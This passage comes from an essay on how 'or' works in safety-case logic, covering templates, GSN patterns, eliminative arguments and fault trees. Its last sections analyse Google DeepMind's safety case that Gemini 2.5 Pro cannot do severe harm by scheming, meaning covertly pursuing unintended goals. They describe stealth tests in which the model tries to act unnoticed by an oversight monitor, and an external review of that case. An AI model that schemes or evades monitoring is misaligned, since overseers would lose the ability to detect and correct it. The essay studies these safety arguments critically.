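The template must also suit the system. In Assurance 2.0, a theory such as the one about young drivers can serve as a template. Barrett and colleagues require the main case to establish that the chosen theory is appropriate and that the author has filled it in soundly.

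In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues compare a theory to a function in a computer program, which is defined once and called wherever it is useful. They require anyone applying a theory to satisfy its preconditions first, which may be sideclaims or some of the subclaims. After applying it, the person must supply all the evidence the theory requires and check that the object, property and environment match those in the theory.

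Experts can also list known doubts in a theory as defeaters, which each user then has to resolve. For the stairwell, one defeater might be that the electronics in an LED bulb fail early in a hot, sealed fitting. The engineers can't settle that doubt when they write the template, because the answer depends on the fitting, but the author of the stairwell case can settle it by checking the fitting.

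Varadarajan and colleagues hope that this division of labour will let specialists certify theories in advance. For an "or" between designs, the specialists could check that each branch implies the claim. Whoever writes the case for a particular stairwell would still have to establish whether it has an LED.

### When the choice stays open

The template works because someone settles the kind of bulb before reviewers assess the case, and because it stays settled. If either condition fails, the author has to return to "and":

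| Situation | What the author must show |
|---|---|
| One bulb of a known kind | That kind lasts long, and the bulb is of that kind |
| A building with both kinds | Both kinds last long, and there are no other kinds in the building |
| A bulb that someone may swap later | Every permitted kind lasts long, and nobody will fit any other |
| A light that switches between bulbs by itself | Each bulb is adequate when it is on, and the switching works |

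Suppose the claim is that all 40 bulbs in a building have a long life, where 30 are LEDs and the other 10 have the 10,000-hour label. If the author kept the "or", the claim could be accepted on evidence about the 30 LEDs alone, before anyone had looked at the other 10.

A different kind of template fits this claim. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, describe one for showing that everything in a set S has some property. The author covers S with smaller sets X₁ to Xₙ and shows that everything in each of them has the property. The argument is sound if

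S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

which means that everything in S belongs to at least one of the smaller sets. Here S is all the bulbs in the building, X₁ the LEDs and X₂ the labelled bulbs. A bulb that belongs to neither set makes the argument unsound, so this author does need a completeness sideclaim.

The author could also go through the building bulb by bulb, using another of Murphy and colleagues' templates, which has one subclaim for each member of a finite set. The author would apply the firm's template 40 times, select a branch each time and join the 40 results with "and". The "or" remains sound because each use of the firm's template concerns a single bulb of a known kind.

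Swapping raises a different problem, because the evidence in the case may describe a bulb that is no longer in use. Suppose the LED in the stairwell breaks after three years, and the caretaker replaces it with whatever is in the cupboard. If the firm will reassess the case after every replacement, the author can apply the template again and select a branch for the new bulb. If the case has to remain valid without reassessment, the author must show that LEDs and labelled bulbs both last long and that the caretaker will use nothing else. A rule that allows only LEDs would reduce this to one branch, but the author would then need evidence that the caretaker follows the rule.

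Now suppose a fitting outside the building holds both an LED and an incandescent bulb, and switches to the incandescent one in extreme cold. The claim is that it always gives enough light. The author can't discard either branch, because the fitting will use both. As with redundant parts, the author must show that each bulb is adequate in its own conditions. The switch must also work in both directions and never leave both bulbs off.

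A firm may also want one safety case for everything it sells. Murphy and colleagues study this problem for software product lines, families of programs that share most of their parts but differ in features. A family with n features can contain up to 2ⁿ products, so ten features may give 1,024, far too many for separate safety cases.

They write a single case and label each claim with the products it applies to. To produce the case for one product, their method removes the claims whose labels do not fit. The firm's case would have a claim about LEDs, labelled "products with an LED", and another about long-life bulbs, labelled "products without one". The argument contains no "or", because the labels determine which subclaims remain, and those are always joined by "and".

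The case for the whole family is supported only if the case for every valid product would be. So the firm must develop the label branch, which could stay undeveloped in the stairwell case. A forgotten option also matters again, because a product that fits none of the labels has no subclaims left to support its claim, and the case for the family then fails. An incomplete template is harmless to someone who wants an argument for only one light.

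### The disjunctive block in Clarissa

In Clarissa's disjunctive block, the parent claim is true if at least one subclaim is true and the sideclaim, if there is one, is true as well. Otherwise the parent claim is unsupported. A template needs no sideclaim about completeness, but it may need one for a condition that all the branches share. The requirement that the bulb is new and burned in could be such a sideclaim:

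| New and burned in | LED | 10,000-hour label | The bulb has a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | unsupported | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | unsupported |
| true | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| unsupported | true | true | unsupported |

In the third row, the bulb is neither an LED nor labelled. This leaves the claim unsupported but not disproved, because an unlabelled incandescent bulb might last for years.

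The fourth row also covers cases where one of the subclaims must be true but there is no evidence for which. Suppose the electrician took the bulb from a box that contained only LEDs and labelled bulbs, can't remember which kind it was, and has since sealed the fitting. Neither subclaim has support by itself, so a disjunctive block leaves the parent claim unsupported. The author would have to argue by cases, with evidence about what was in the box and an argument for each kind of bulb.

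In a logic program, "or" takes the form of several rules for the same claim:

`long_life :- new_and_burned_in, led.`

`long_life :- new_and_burned_in, labelled_10000_hours.`

The computer can reach the conclusion if just one of the rules succeeds. Adding a third rule gives every user of the program another way to reach it, so a single bad rule is enough to make the program unreliable.

The designers of Clarissa considered a simpler solution, which was to keep one kind of decomposition block and have the software read it as "and" in arguments that support a claim and as "or" in arguments that refute one. Bloomfield and colleagues preferred a separate block because whoever writes the argument then has to choose deliberately, and reviewers can see the choice in the diagram.

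Their own example gives another reason. The argument that the bulb has a long life is a supporting argument, so the automatic reading would have joined its branches with "and". The software would then have accepted only LED bulbs that also had a 10,000-hour label.

A separate block for "or" doesn't prevent an author from using it wrongly, but it shows reviewers where to look. For each disjunctive block in a supporting argument, they can ask who chooses between the branches, and when. If the designer chose before this assessment, only one branch should still be in use. If the system chooses while it is running, the block is wrong.

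### Choice in the Goal Structuring Notation

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a stricter rule about finished cases. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) has no symbol for "or" in the core notation. Even when an author draws two separate lines of argument under one claim, the claim needs both.

Alternatives appear only in an extension for templates, which are usually called patterns in this notation. A solid diamond marks a choice, and a label such as "1 of 3" gives the number of branches to select. If there is no label, the author may select one or more branches. The author must remove or fill in every pattern symbol before delivering the finished argument. The only exception SCSC allows is to deliver the pattern with a data table that settles every choice.

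Assurance 2.0 would benefit from the same rule. An "or" left over from a template looks the same as an "or" used by mistake, so reviewers have to investigate both. If authors always removed the unused branches, any "or" remaining in a supporting argument would be a warning sign.

A hollow ball in the notation marks an optional branch, which an author may include or leave out. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) reports that people confused "choice" with "option" in earlier versions. The difference affects safety because if the LED branch and the label branch were both optional, an author could leave out both and have no argument. A choice labelled "1 of 2" requires one of them.

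Some choices require more than one branch. SCSC gives the example of a claim needing at least two out of five possible forms of argument. One true subclaim is not enough here, as it would be with an ordinary "or". The writer of the pattern must show that any two of the five suffice, which means checking ten pairs. Whoever uses the pattern then selects two and joins them with "and" in the finished case.

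In *Safety Case Patterns* (2015), Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center define these symbols mathematically, using one notation for a claim that needs all its branches and another for a claim that offers a choice. A choice has a set of branches and a range from L to H. To resolve it, the person writing the safety case selects at least L and at most H of the branches and replaces the choice with an ordinary link to each selected branch.

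They then define the meaning of a pattern as the set of all the finished arguments that an author can produce from it. If the choice is the only thing left open, the size of the set is easy to calculate:

| Choice | Finished arguments in the set |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 |
| 3 branches, no label | 7 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 26 |

On this definition, a pattern with a "1 of 3" choice offers three possible arguments, none of which contains an "or". It does not assert that one of three subclaims is true. The "or" in a template connects arguments that an author could write, and it is gone by the time there is a safety case to assess.

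The order in which an author fills in a pattern can change the result. Denney and Pai mention choices inside loops, where part of a pattern repeats. Order can also matter when an author copies part of a pattern for each of several components. Suppose a building has ten lights and the pattern allows two kinds of bulb. If the author chooses a kind first and then makes ten copies of the argument, all ten lights must have the same kind, so there are two possible results. If the author makes the copies first and then chooses a kind for each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results. Only the second order works for a building with both kinds of bulb.

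Two years earlier, Denney and Pai had complained in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* that existing tools did little more than copy a pattern and leave the author to replace its abstract parts by hand. They built automatic instantiation into their tool, AdvoCATE. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai (2022) report that they and their colleagues have used the tool in real projects on unmanned aircraft.

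Their definition governs the form of an argument, such as which kinds of element an author may connect and how many branches to select, but it does not require a branch to imply the claim above it. If the firm added "the bulb came in attractive packaging" as a third option, an author could select it and produce a well-formed but worthless argument.

Murphy and colleagues include the missing requirement in their definition of a template. Each template has a correctness criterion, and the template is valid only if meeting that criterion guarantees that the subclaims together imply the parent claim. Engineers can prove this once for all future uses of a template written in formal logic, but for a claim in ordinary language, such as the one about light bulbs, someone still has to read each branch and decide whether it is enough.

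## "Or" in arguments that try to refute a claim

An argument against a claim can keep its "or", unlike a template, where someone removes the "or" before reviewers assess the case. For example, a critic who wants to show that a road tunnel can flood may argue that its pumps are too weak, its power can fail or its drains can block, and only one of these has to be true.

Safety engineers also use this kind of argument to support a claim. In an eliminative argument, they start from the opposite claim, "the system is unsafe", list the ways it could be true and refute each one. If the list is complete and every refutation succeeds, the system is safe. Proving one item on the list would be enough to support the claim above the "or", but refuting that claim requires refuting every item.

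### From Bacon to a particle accelerator

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that a scientist could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) applied the idea to systems that rely on software. The method is attractive partly because it works against confirmation bias. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) describes the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

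Goodenough and colleagues consider the claim that the design of a keypad for entering settings on a medical device does not lead to entry errors. They list three ways this could be false: a user may press two keys at once, users may read the markings differently, or one press may register twice. They then break the doubt about the markings into six more specific doubts and mark four of them as eliminated. The remaining two are that the keypad's testers were not typical users and that the test conditions were not typical. They write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read "4 out of 6", and stress that it is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

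On this scale, total confidence means only that no identified doubt remains. An author who thinks of just one doubt and removes it has 1|1. Goodenough and colleagues therefore add the doubt that the list may be incomplete because nobody noticed some relevant design error.

Simon Diemert and Jeffrey Joyce of Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company, have applied the method in industry. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, mentions eight years of projects that used it. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes a large public example, an argument about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator, from damage by its own beams. Four safety engineers who were new to the system built the argument, which has 509 elements, in about three months.

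One of its claims is that a subsystem takes less than 100 microseconds to pass on the signal to remove the beams. Four defeaters below it each describe a failure that could block, delay or otherwise disturb the signal. Any one of them could make the claim false, so the engineers had to answer all four. Ten of the whole argument's 105 defeaters exposed risks that nobody had mitigated, and CERN's experts confirmed all ten.

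### How "and" becomes "or"

Bloomfield and colleagues derive the "or" from the supporting argument for a system with two redundant subsystems. If P, Q and R stand for its three subclaims, the derivation has three lines:

1. P ∧ Q ∧ R ⊃ safe
2. ¬(P ∧ Q ∧ R) ⊃ ¬safe
3. ¬P ∨ ¬Q ∨ ¬R ⊃ ¬safe

Line 1 is the supporting argument that if all three subclaims are true, the system is safe. Line 2 puts "not" in front of both sides. Line 3 applies De Morgan's law to the left-hand side, which turns "and" into "or".

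The step from line 2 to line 3 is always correct. The step from line 1 to line 2 denies the antecedent, since line 1 does not cover the case where a subclaim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues concede in a footnote that this step needs careful justification, and that it is valid if the "if" in line 1 can be strengthened to "if and only if".

Any statement "if X then Y" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not Y then not X". If every cat is an animal, then whatever is not an animal is not a cat. Line 2 is the contrapositive of this formula:

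safe ⊃ P ∧ Q ∧ R

This formula is the converse of line 1, which makes the three subclaims together sufficient for safety. The converse makes each subclaim necessary. To use the "or" in line 3, an author therefore has to show that the system cannot be safe if any one of P, Q and R is false.

### A broken pump is not a flood

Bloomfield and colleagues give three reasons why the redundant system might be unsafe: "A is not working safely", "B is not working safely" and "neither is working safely". They say that any one of these is sufficient, which contradicts their assumption that the system needs only one working subsystem. When pump A broke down in March, pump B kept the tunnel dry, so the first reason was true but the system was still safe.

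"Not working safely" could mean something worse than a breakdown. A pump that catches fire may endanger the tunnel even if the other pump works. On that reading, the first two reasons may each be sufficient, but an ordinary breakdown is no longer an example of either. The third reason is redundant on any reading, because if neither subsystem is working safely, the first reason is true.

The step holds if the author negates the cases in which the tunnel has to stay dry, instead of negating statements about single pumps:

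| Supporting argument | Negation |
|---|---|
| The tunnel stays dry if both pumps work | The tunnel can flood when both pumps work |
| The tunnel stays dry if only pump A works | The tunnel can flood when only pump A works |
| The tunnel stays dry if only pump B works | The tunnel can flood when only pump B works |
| At least one pump works whenever the tunnel would flood without one | Both pumps can be broken when the tunnel would flood without one |

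Each claim on the right is enough by itself to show that the tunnel can flood. The list is also complete, because any flood must happen with both pumps working, one working, or neither. The implication now runs both ways, and "or" correctly joins the claims on the right.

A critic can establish the first of them by showing that the two pumps together trip the circuit breaker, and can then ignore the other three. But showing only that pump A sometimes breaks down does not establish any of the four. The critic would also need evidence that pump B can be broken at the same time or cannot cope alone.

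### Proving "unsafe" and refuting it

The derivation is useful to someone who wants to prove that a system is unsafe. The author of an eliminative argument wants to refute that claim and needs the contrapositive of line 1:

¬safe ⊃ ¬P ∨ ¬Q ∨ ¬R

If the system is unsafe, at least one of the three listed failures must be real. So if the author rules out all three, the system is safe. This reasoning is valid because line 1 is equivalent to its contrapositive. But line 1 is true only if the supporting argument has left nothing out, so the eliminative argument depends on the same completeness sideclaim.

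| Aim | What to do with the listed failures | What the list must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Prove "the system is unsafe" | Establish one | The established failure is enough by itself |
| Refute "the system is unsafe" | Exclude all | No other failure could make the system unsafe |

A list of possible faults can be suitable for supporting a safety claim but not for refuting it. Take the list "pump A is broken, pump B is broken, or the pumps interfere with each other". Ruling out all three may well show that the tunnel stays dry, but establishing that pump A is broken does not show that the tunnel floods.

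A weather example from Diemert and colleagues works the other way round. The claim is that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow, and the doubts are that there may be too little moisture and that it may not get cold enough. Either would prevent snow, but ruling out both does not guarantee it, because the moisture could fall as freezing rain.

Whether a failure is enough by itself to refute a claim can depend on how the author words it. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives the presence of a hazard as an example of something that contradicts a claim of safety. Fire is a hazard in the chemistry laboratory, but the vents control it, so a critic would have to show that there is a hazard the laboratory does not control.

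Completeness is the harder condition to meet. Diemert and colleagues observe that listing doubts replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the claim with the question of whether anyone has overlooked a doubt. Viger, Murphy and colleagues used generative AI to search for doubts, producing 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one nuclear and one automotive. The developers of those cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. That is a good reason to run such a search, but a search that finds nothing new cannot prove that the list is complete.

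Eliminative arguments also face a philosophical objection. Refuting "the system is unsafe" establishes that it is not unsafe, and classical logic treats this as equivalent to "the system is safe". Intuitionistic logic, which requires a direct construction for every proof, does not allow the two negations to cancel. Bloomfield and Rushby keep classical logic but prefer positive arguments. They point out that even an ordinary argument over hazards is somewhat like an eliminative argument, because engineers can never know that they have found every hazard. Such an argument shows only that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

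For a claim such as "the tunnel can flood", cancelling two negations seems harmless. It is dangerous, however, to infer "the tunnel cannot flood" from "nobody has shown that the tunnel can flood". In Assurance 2.0, the claim that the tunnel can flood is "unsupported" if nobody has shown it and "false" if the tunnel cannot flood. An eliminative argument benefits only when the claim is false.

### Exact defeaters and the electric light

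An eliminative argument in Assurance 2.0 starts with an exact defeater. Under the claim "the light is OK", the author places its negation, "the light is faulty", and then tries to refute it. The exact defeater reverses the truth value:

| Exact defeater: "the light is faulty" | Claim: "the light is OK" |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| unsupported | unsupported |

If an ordinary defeater turns out to be true, the claim it points to becomes unsupported rather than false, because the defeater may not be the claim's exact negation. Clarissa cannot determine whether one English sentence negates another, so the author has to mark a defeater as exact when it does.

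Bloomfield and colleagues use both kinds of defeater in their example of the newly installed light. The reviewer's doubt, that a light that works now may soon fail, is an ordinary defeater. A disjunctive block supports it with three possibilities, any one of which would confirm the doubt: the bulb, the switch or the wiring is OK now but will soon fail. To refute the possibility about the bulb, Bloomfield and colleagues attach an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", and support it with the LED branch of the template.

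The truth values then pass upwards:

1. Evidence that the bulb is an LED makes "the bulb has a long life" true.
2. This claim is an exact defeater, so "the bulb is OK now but wears out" is false.
3. Nobody has investigated the future of the switch or the wiring, so those two possibilities are unsupported.
4. None of the three possibilities is true, so the reviewer's doubt is unsupported.
5. An unsupported doubt still counts against the sideclaim it points to, so the sideclaim is unsupported, and so is "the light is OK".

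This is a sensible result, because the switch may fail next week.

The exact defeater in the example is not strictly the negation of the claim, because "the bulb has a long life" and "the bulb is OK now but wears out" are both false if the bulb is already broken. This is harmless as long as the author only infers "does not wear out soon" from "long life". In the other direction, Clarissa would infer that any bulb without a long life must be working now. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the block's justification should explain why one claim negates the other, possibly by refining both claims.

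### When every branch is false

Suppose the electrician goes on to show that the switch and the wiring will last as well. All three possibilities are now false, and the reviewer's doubt ought to be refuted. Under the published rules it is not, because a disjunctive block can only make its parent claim true or leave it unsupported:

| Bulb soon fails | Switch soon fails | Wiring soon fails | The reviewer's doubt |
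|---|---|---|---|
| true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| false | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| false | false | false | unsupported |

The doubt is never false, so "the light is OK" stays unsupported however much the electrician proves. The same problem affects a simpler diagram that Bloomfield and colleagues present as an eliminative argument. It has the exact defeater "the light is faulty" above a disjunctive block of possible reasons. Refuting every reason still leaves both "the light is faulty" and "the light is OK" unsupported. Under a literal reading of the rules, an eliminative argument of this form can never succeed.

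Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report leads to the same conclusion. In it, only contradicting evidence, such as a failed test, or an exact defeater can make a claim false.

The rule is justified because a disjunctive block is a claim that each listed reason would be enough to make the light faulty, not that the list is complete. For example, the bulb, the switch and the wiring could all be in order while the socket is corroded.

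The example of the four new tyres was an exception because its subclaims were equivalent to the parent claim. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote about subclaims joined by "and", but the same reasoning applies to "or". Suppose the light is faulty if and only if at least one of the listed reasons is true. Then refuting all the reasons refutes "the light is faulty".

The footnote's advice to use an exact defeater in such cases doesn't help much here. The author would have to put "the light is not faulty" under "the light is faulty", which is under "the light is OK". Bloomfield and colleagues warn elsewhere that such a double negation achieves nothing. The author would end up supporting "the light is not faulty" with an ordinary decomposition joined by "and", which could have gone directly under the top claim.

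A better repair would be to add a rule that makes the parent claim false when all the subclaims are false and the list is complete. In a logic program, with a minus sign for "it is false that", the rule would be:

`-light_faulty :- -bulb_faulty, -switch_faulty, -wiring_faulty, list_complete.`

The commas mean "and", so refuting a claim supported by "or" requires a conjunction that includes the completeness sideclaim, just as an ordinary supporting argument does. That sideclaim should apply only to this rule. If it applied to the whole block, a critic who found a broken switch would also have to prove that the list of faults was complete before concluding that the light is faulty.

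The gap may cause little trouble in practice. When Bloomfield and colleagues published the rules in May 2024, Clarissa did not yet support refutations, and authors could manually mark a doubt as addressed. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby apply the logical test and the confidence calculation only to "strictly positive cases", after the author has dealt with the doubts.

In the light example, Bloomfield and colleagues would normally accept the doubt and add the branch about the future, rather than refute the three possibilities. In that branch, the possibilities would become positive claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring will each last. The light needs all three, so "and" would replace "or".

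### The "or" gate in a fault tree

Engineers also use "or" in fault trees, which are diagrams that start from an unwanted event and trace it down to the failures that could cause it. The event above an "or" gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. An "and" gate requires all of them. If the tunnel's two pumps share a power supply, a small fault tree might be:

flood ≡ power fails ∨ (pump A fails ∧ pump B fails)

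A power failure is enough to cause a flood, so it goes directly under the "or" gate. The failure of a single pump is not enough, so the two pump failures go under an "and" gate. De Morgan's law turns the tree into the conditions for a dry tunnel:

no flood ≡ power works ∧ (pump A works ∨ pump B works)

The sign ≡ matters because it means that the event above a gate occurs if and only if the events below meet the gate's condition. The analyst can therefore calculate the chance of a flood. Suppose that when the tunnel needs pumping, the power fails one time in 1,000, each pump fails one time in 100, and all these failures are independent. The chance of a flood is then about 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011.

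If the analyst forgot that the drains can block, the tree still correctly shows that a power failure causes a flood, but the figure of 11 in 10,000 is too low. As with the list of reasons why a light might be faulty, an omission undermines a proof that nothing will go wrong but not a proof that something can.

An author who turns this tree into a safety case should change its gates. To argue that the tunnel will stay dry, the author has to exclude both inputs of the "or" gate, and so joins two subclaims with "and": the power will not fail when the tunnel needs pumping, and the pumps will not both fail. The "and" gate over the pumps becomes an "or", but it stays inside a single subclaim, as in the proof by cases.

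## A disputed "or" in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The event above an "and" gate cannot happen if any of its inputs is missing. Google DeepMind relied on this principle in 2025 when it argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Mary Phuong and colleagues set out the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They hold that a model would need two capabilities to do such harm:

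- Stealth is the ability to act without the overseers noticing. The model would need as much of it as the most skilled humans have.
- Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about its own deployment and use them. A basic level would be enough.

They then argue that the model lacks sufficient stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness. The argument doesn't assume that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder to prove.

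### What the tests found

Google DeepMind tested stealth with five challenges and situational awareness with eleven. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many requests as it can, while a separate system occasionally checks whether it is following the rules. In the situational awareness challenge, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model has to notice that this limit is preventing it from finishing its task.

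| Model | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No success on 8 of 11 challenges | Low success on 3 of 5 challenges |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 11 challenges solved | 1 of 4 challenges solved |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each challenge. Its highest success rate on a situational awareness challenge was 42%. On the two stealth challenges where it did better, it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, and the second figure is close to human performance. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google counts five stealth challenges in one place and four in another. Google now has newer models, such as the one in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), so these results illustrate the argument but don't show what current models can do.

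### What the "or" depends on

Let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is:

1. H ⊃ S ∧ A
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A
3. Therefore ¬H

By De Morgan's law, line 2 is equivalent to ¬(S ∧ A). The contrapositive of line 1 then gives line 3, so the argument is valid.

Lines 1 and 2 are joined by "and" because the conclusion needs both. The "or" occurs only inside line 2, where it is harmless. Line 2 is the claim that the model lacks one capability or the other, so showing that it lacks stealth is enough to establish line 2.

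Whether the model is safe depends much more on line 1, which combines two claims:

H ⊃ S ∧ A ≡ (H ⊃ S) ∧ (H ⊃ A)

An author who shows only that the model lacks situational awareness relies on the claim that scheming requires it. If a model could do severe harm without situational awareness, line 2 would still be true, but the conclusion would no longer follow.

The level of stealth in line 1 also has to match the level that scheming requires. Scheming is covert by definition, so it takes some stealth, but line 1 is the stronger claim that it takes top human-level stealth. If an ordinary amount were enough, a model could fall short of the top human level and still be dangerous.

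### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, examines the argument using Assurance 2.0. The team of six worked about one day a week for three months. Barrett had also led the analysis of the seven-day claim, and Bloomfield co-authored Assurance 2.0. Both men know the method very well but are not neutral about whether an author should use "or".

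Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Two later took one branch each, looked for defeaters in every element and criticised each other's work. The team also listed ways an AI model could cause severe harm, judged how strongly the tests supported the claims, and wrote counter-cases (structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion).

They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard of a deployment decision.

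The reviewers list the disjunctive argument among the departures from the rules of Claims, Arguments, Evidence. They say the notation's guidance discourages such arguments because "in many cases both subclaims are needed to provide adequate confidence". Discouraging such arguments is weaker than prohibiting them, and the quoted reason leaves open whether both subclaims are needed here.

Two of their defeaters are more specific. The first is that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because it may receive the information it needs. The second is that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could cause harm openly, for instance if people approved of its actions. For each defeater, the reviewers recommend changing the "or" to "and". But both are objections to line 1. If scheming requires both capabilities, the "or" is sound. If it doesn't,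 the mistake is in line 1, and the "or" makes it more serious. The second defeater is also partly irrelevant, because harm done openly is not scheming.

The reviewers also found that the case lacked side-warrants, or sideclaims. Line 2 doesn't need one about completeness, for the same reason that a template doesn't, but line 1 does. Google says that it expects three threats to be important: sabotage of code, research and decisions. Someone has to show that these are the only routes to severe harm, or the top claim has to be limited to them. The top claim in the diagram has no such limit, because it states that "model X" could not do severe harm in "deployment Y", even if the model's goals were not the intended ones.

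### Do accidents count against a claim about scheming?

Phuong and colleagues base the need for top human-level stealth on a comparison with employees. They claim that only the most skilled humans can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, and that an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Their diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting the point, and offered two counter-examples.

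On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate that Britain alone lost $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Nobody was scheming in either case, so neither refutes line 1. But the accidents do count against the reason for believing it, because ordinary employees under ordinary oversight caused enormous losses. If a company's controls let through a harmful change made by mistake, we can't assume they would stop the same change made on purpose, so the claim about stealth is unsupported.

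Even this depends on what "severe" means, which the safety case doesn't define. The reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's losses were less than half the $1 billion threshold. In another paper, Google DeepMind described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. By that standard, even the CrowdStrike failure might not count as severe.

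A third example, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is closer to scheming. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders, who was under ordinary oversight, deliberately hid unauthorised positions. Google DeepMind could reply that he was exceptionally good at hiding things, in which case the example would support the need for stealth. To settle this, someone would have to define "top human-level" before looking at the cases.

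The top claim, as worded in the diagram, covers all harm, so accidents count more directly against it. The reviewers understand that the broad wording was intentional, because Phuong and colleagues assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, CrowdStrike is a fair comparison.

For situational awareness, the safety case cites expert consensus. The reviewers agree that one cited work, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but that work doesn't specify how much. Another, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require none, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it. Those failures are relevant to the broad top claim but not to line 1.

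### Template, second argument or refutation?

"Model X" and "deployment Y" look like blanks in a template. "Or" would be acceptable in a template, because one developer could fill in the stealth branch and another the awareness branch. But Phuong and colleagues present evidence about particular models under both branches and don't select one. If the case is a template, someone still has to turn it into a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro by choosing a branch or joining the two with "and".

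The choice of branch may also change, because the case is meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. An LED doesn't change, but developers keep making their models more capable, and the reviewers point out that situational awareness is useful in a product. If one successor lacks only stealth and the next lacks only situational awareness, Line 2 is true of each, but neither branch is true of both, just as neither pump worked all year in the tunnel.

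The two branches could also be diverse arguments for one claim:

- Scheming requires stealth, and the model lacks it.
- Scheming requires situational awareness, and the model lacks it.

Each argument would be enough alone if its premises were true. Bloomfield and Rushby would still join them with "and" in the logical test, and then give credit for the doubts that at least one of them removes. How much credit the arguments should get depends on how different they are, and here the same laboratory tested the same model with the same kind of test.

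Refutation fits best. The argument tries to refute the claim that the model can cause severe harm by scheming. Unlike a flood, which any one of several faults could cause, the dangerous outcome here is supposed to require two things at once, so excluding one is enough. With the other routes to severe harm included, the fault tree would be:

severe harm ≡ (S ∧ A) ∨ other routes

no severe harm ≡ (¬S ∨ ¬A) ∧ no other routes

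The "or" is legitimate, but only inside one subclaim, which must be joined by "and" to an argument about everything else. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar result for a safety case about a company called RobotCorp. One branch of that case includes the claim that harm from scheming cannot arise without stealth and situational awareness, but doesn't prove that every pathway requires them. The complete case makes up for this by examining the risk pathways separately and adding controls.

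### If both inabilities had to be shown

Changing the "or" in line 2 to "and" would allow a weaker line 1. There are four possibilities:

| Stealth | Situational awareness | Harm by scheming is impossible if |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | the argument gives no reason |
| present | absent | scheming requires situational awareness |
| absent | present | scheming requires stealth |
| absent | absent | scheming requires at least one of the two |

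With "or", the model could be in any of the last three rows, so the author needs both claims about what scheming requires. With "and", only the last row remains, and the argument becomes:

1. H ⊃ S ∨ A
2. ¬S ∧ ¬A
3. Therefore ¬H

This version requires the model to lack both stealth and awareness, so neither of the reviewers' specific defeaters applies, because each involves a model that has only one of them. It doesn't rule out harm that requires neither capability. The reviewers point out that staff may rely on AI until nobody understands the systems any more, or that an employee may mistakenly give a model far too much access. A safety case for scheming could leave these risks to another argument, but a case for the broad top claim would have to address them.

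The price is that line 2 becomes harder to establish. Suppose an assessor has 10% doubt about each inability. The cost of "and" then depends on whether the two doubts have a common source:

| Relation between the doubts | Doubt about line 2 with "or" | Doubt about line 2 with "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Half of each doubt is shared | about 5% | about 15% |
| Always wrong together | 10% | 10% |

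"Or" looks far better if the doubts are independent, but if they always go together, using "and" doesn't lower confidence in line 2 and still allows the weaker line 1. In the middle row, an assessor might be 70% confident that scheming requires both capabilities and 90% confident that it requires at least one. If these judgements are independent of the doubts about line 2, the argument with "or" gives about 66% confidence and the one with "and" about 77%. An assessor who was sure that scheming requires both would get the opposite ranking.

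### Could both inabilities turn out to be false?

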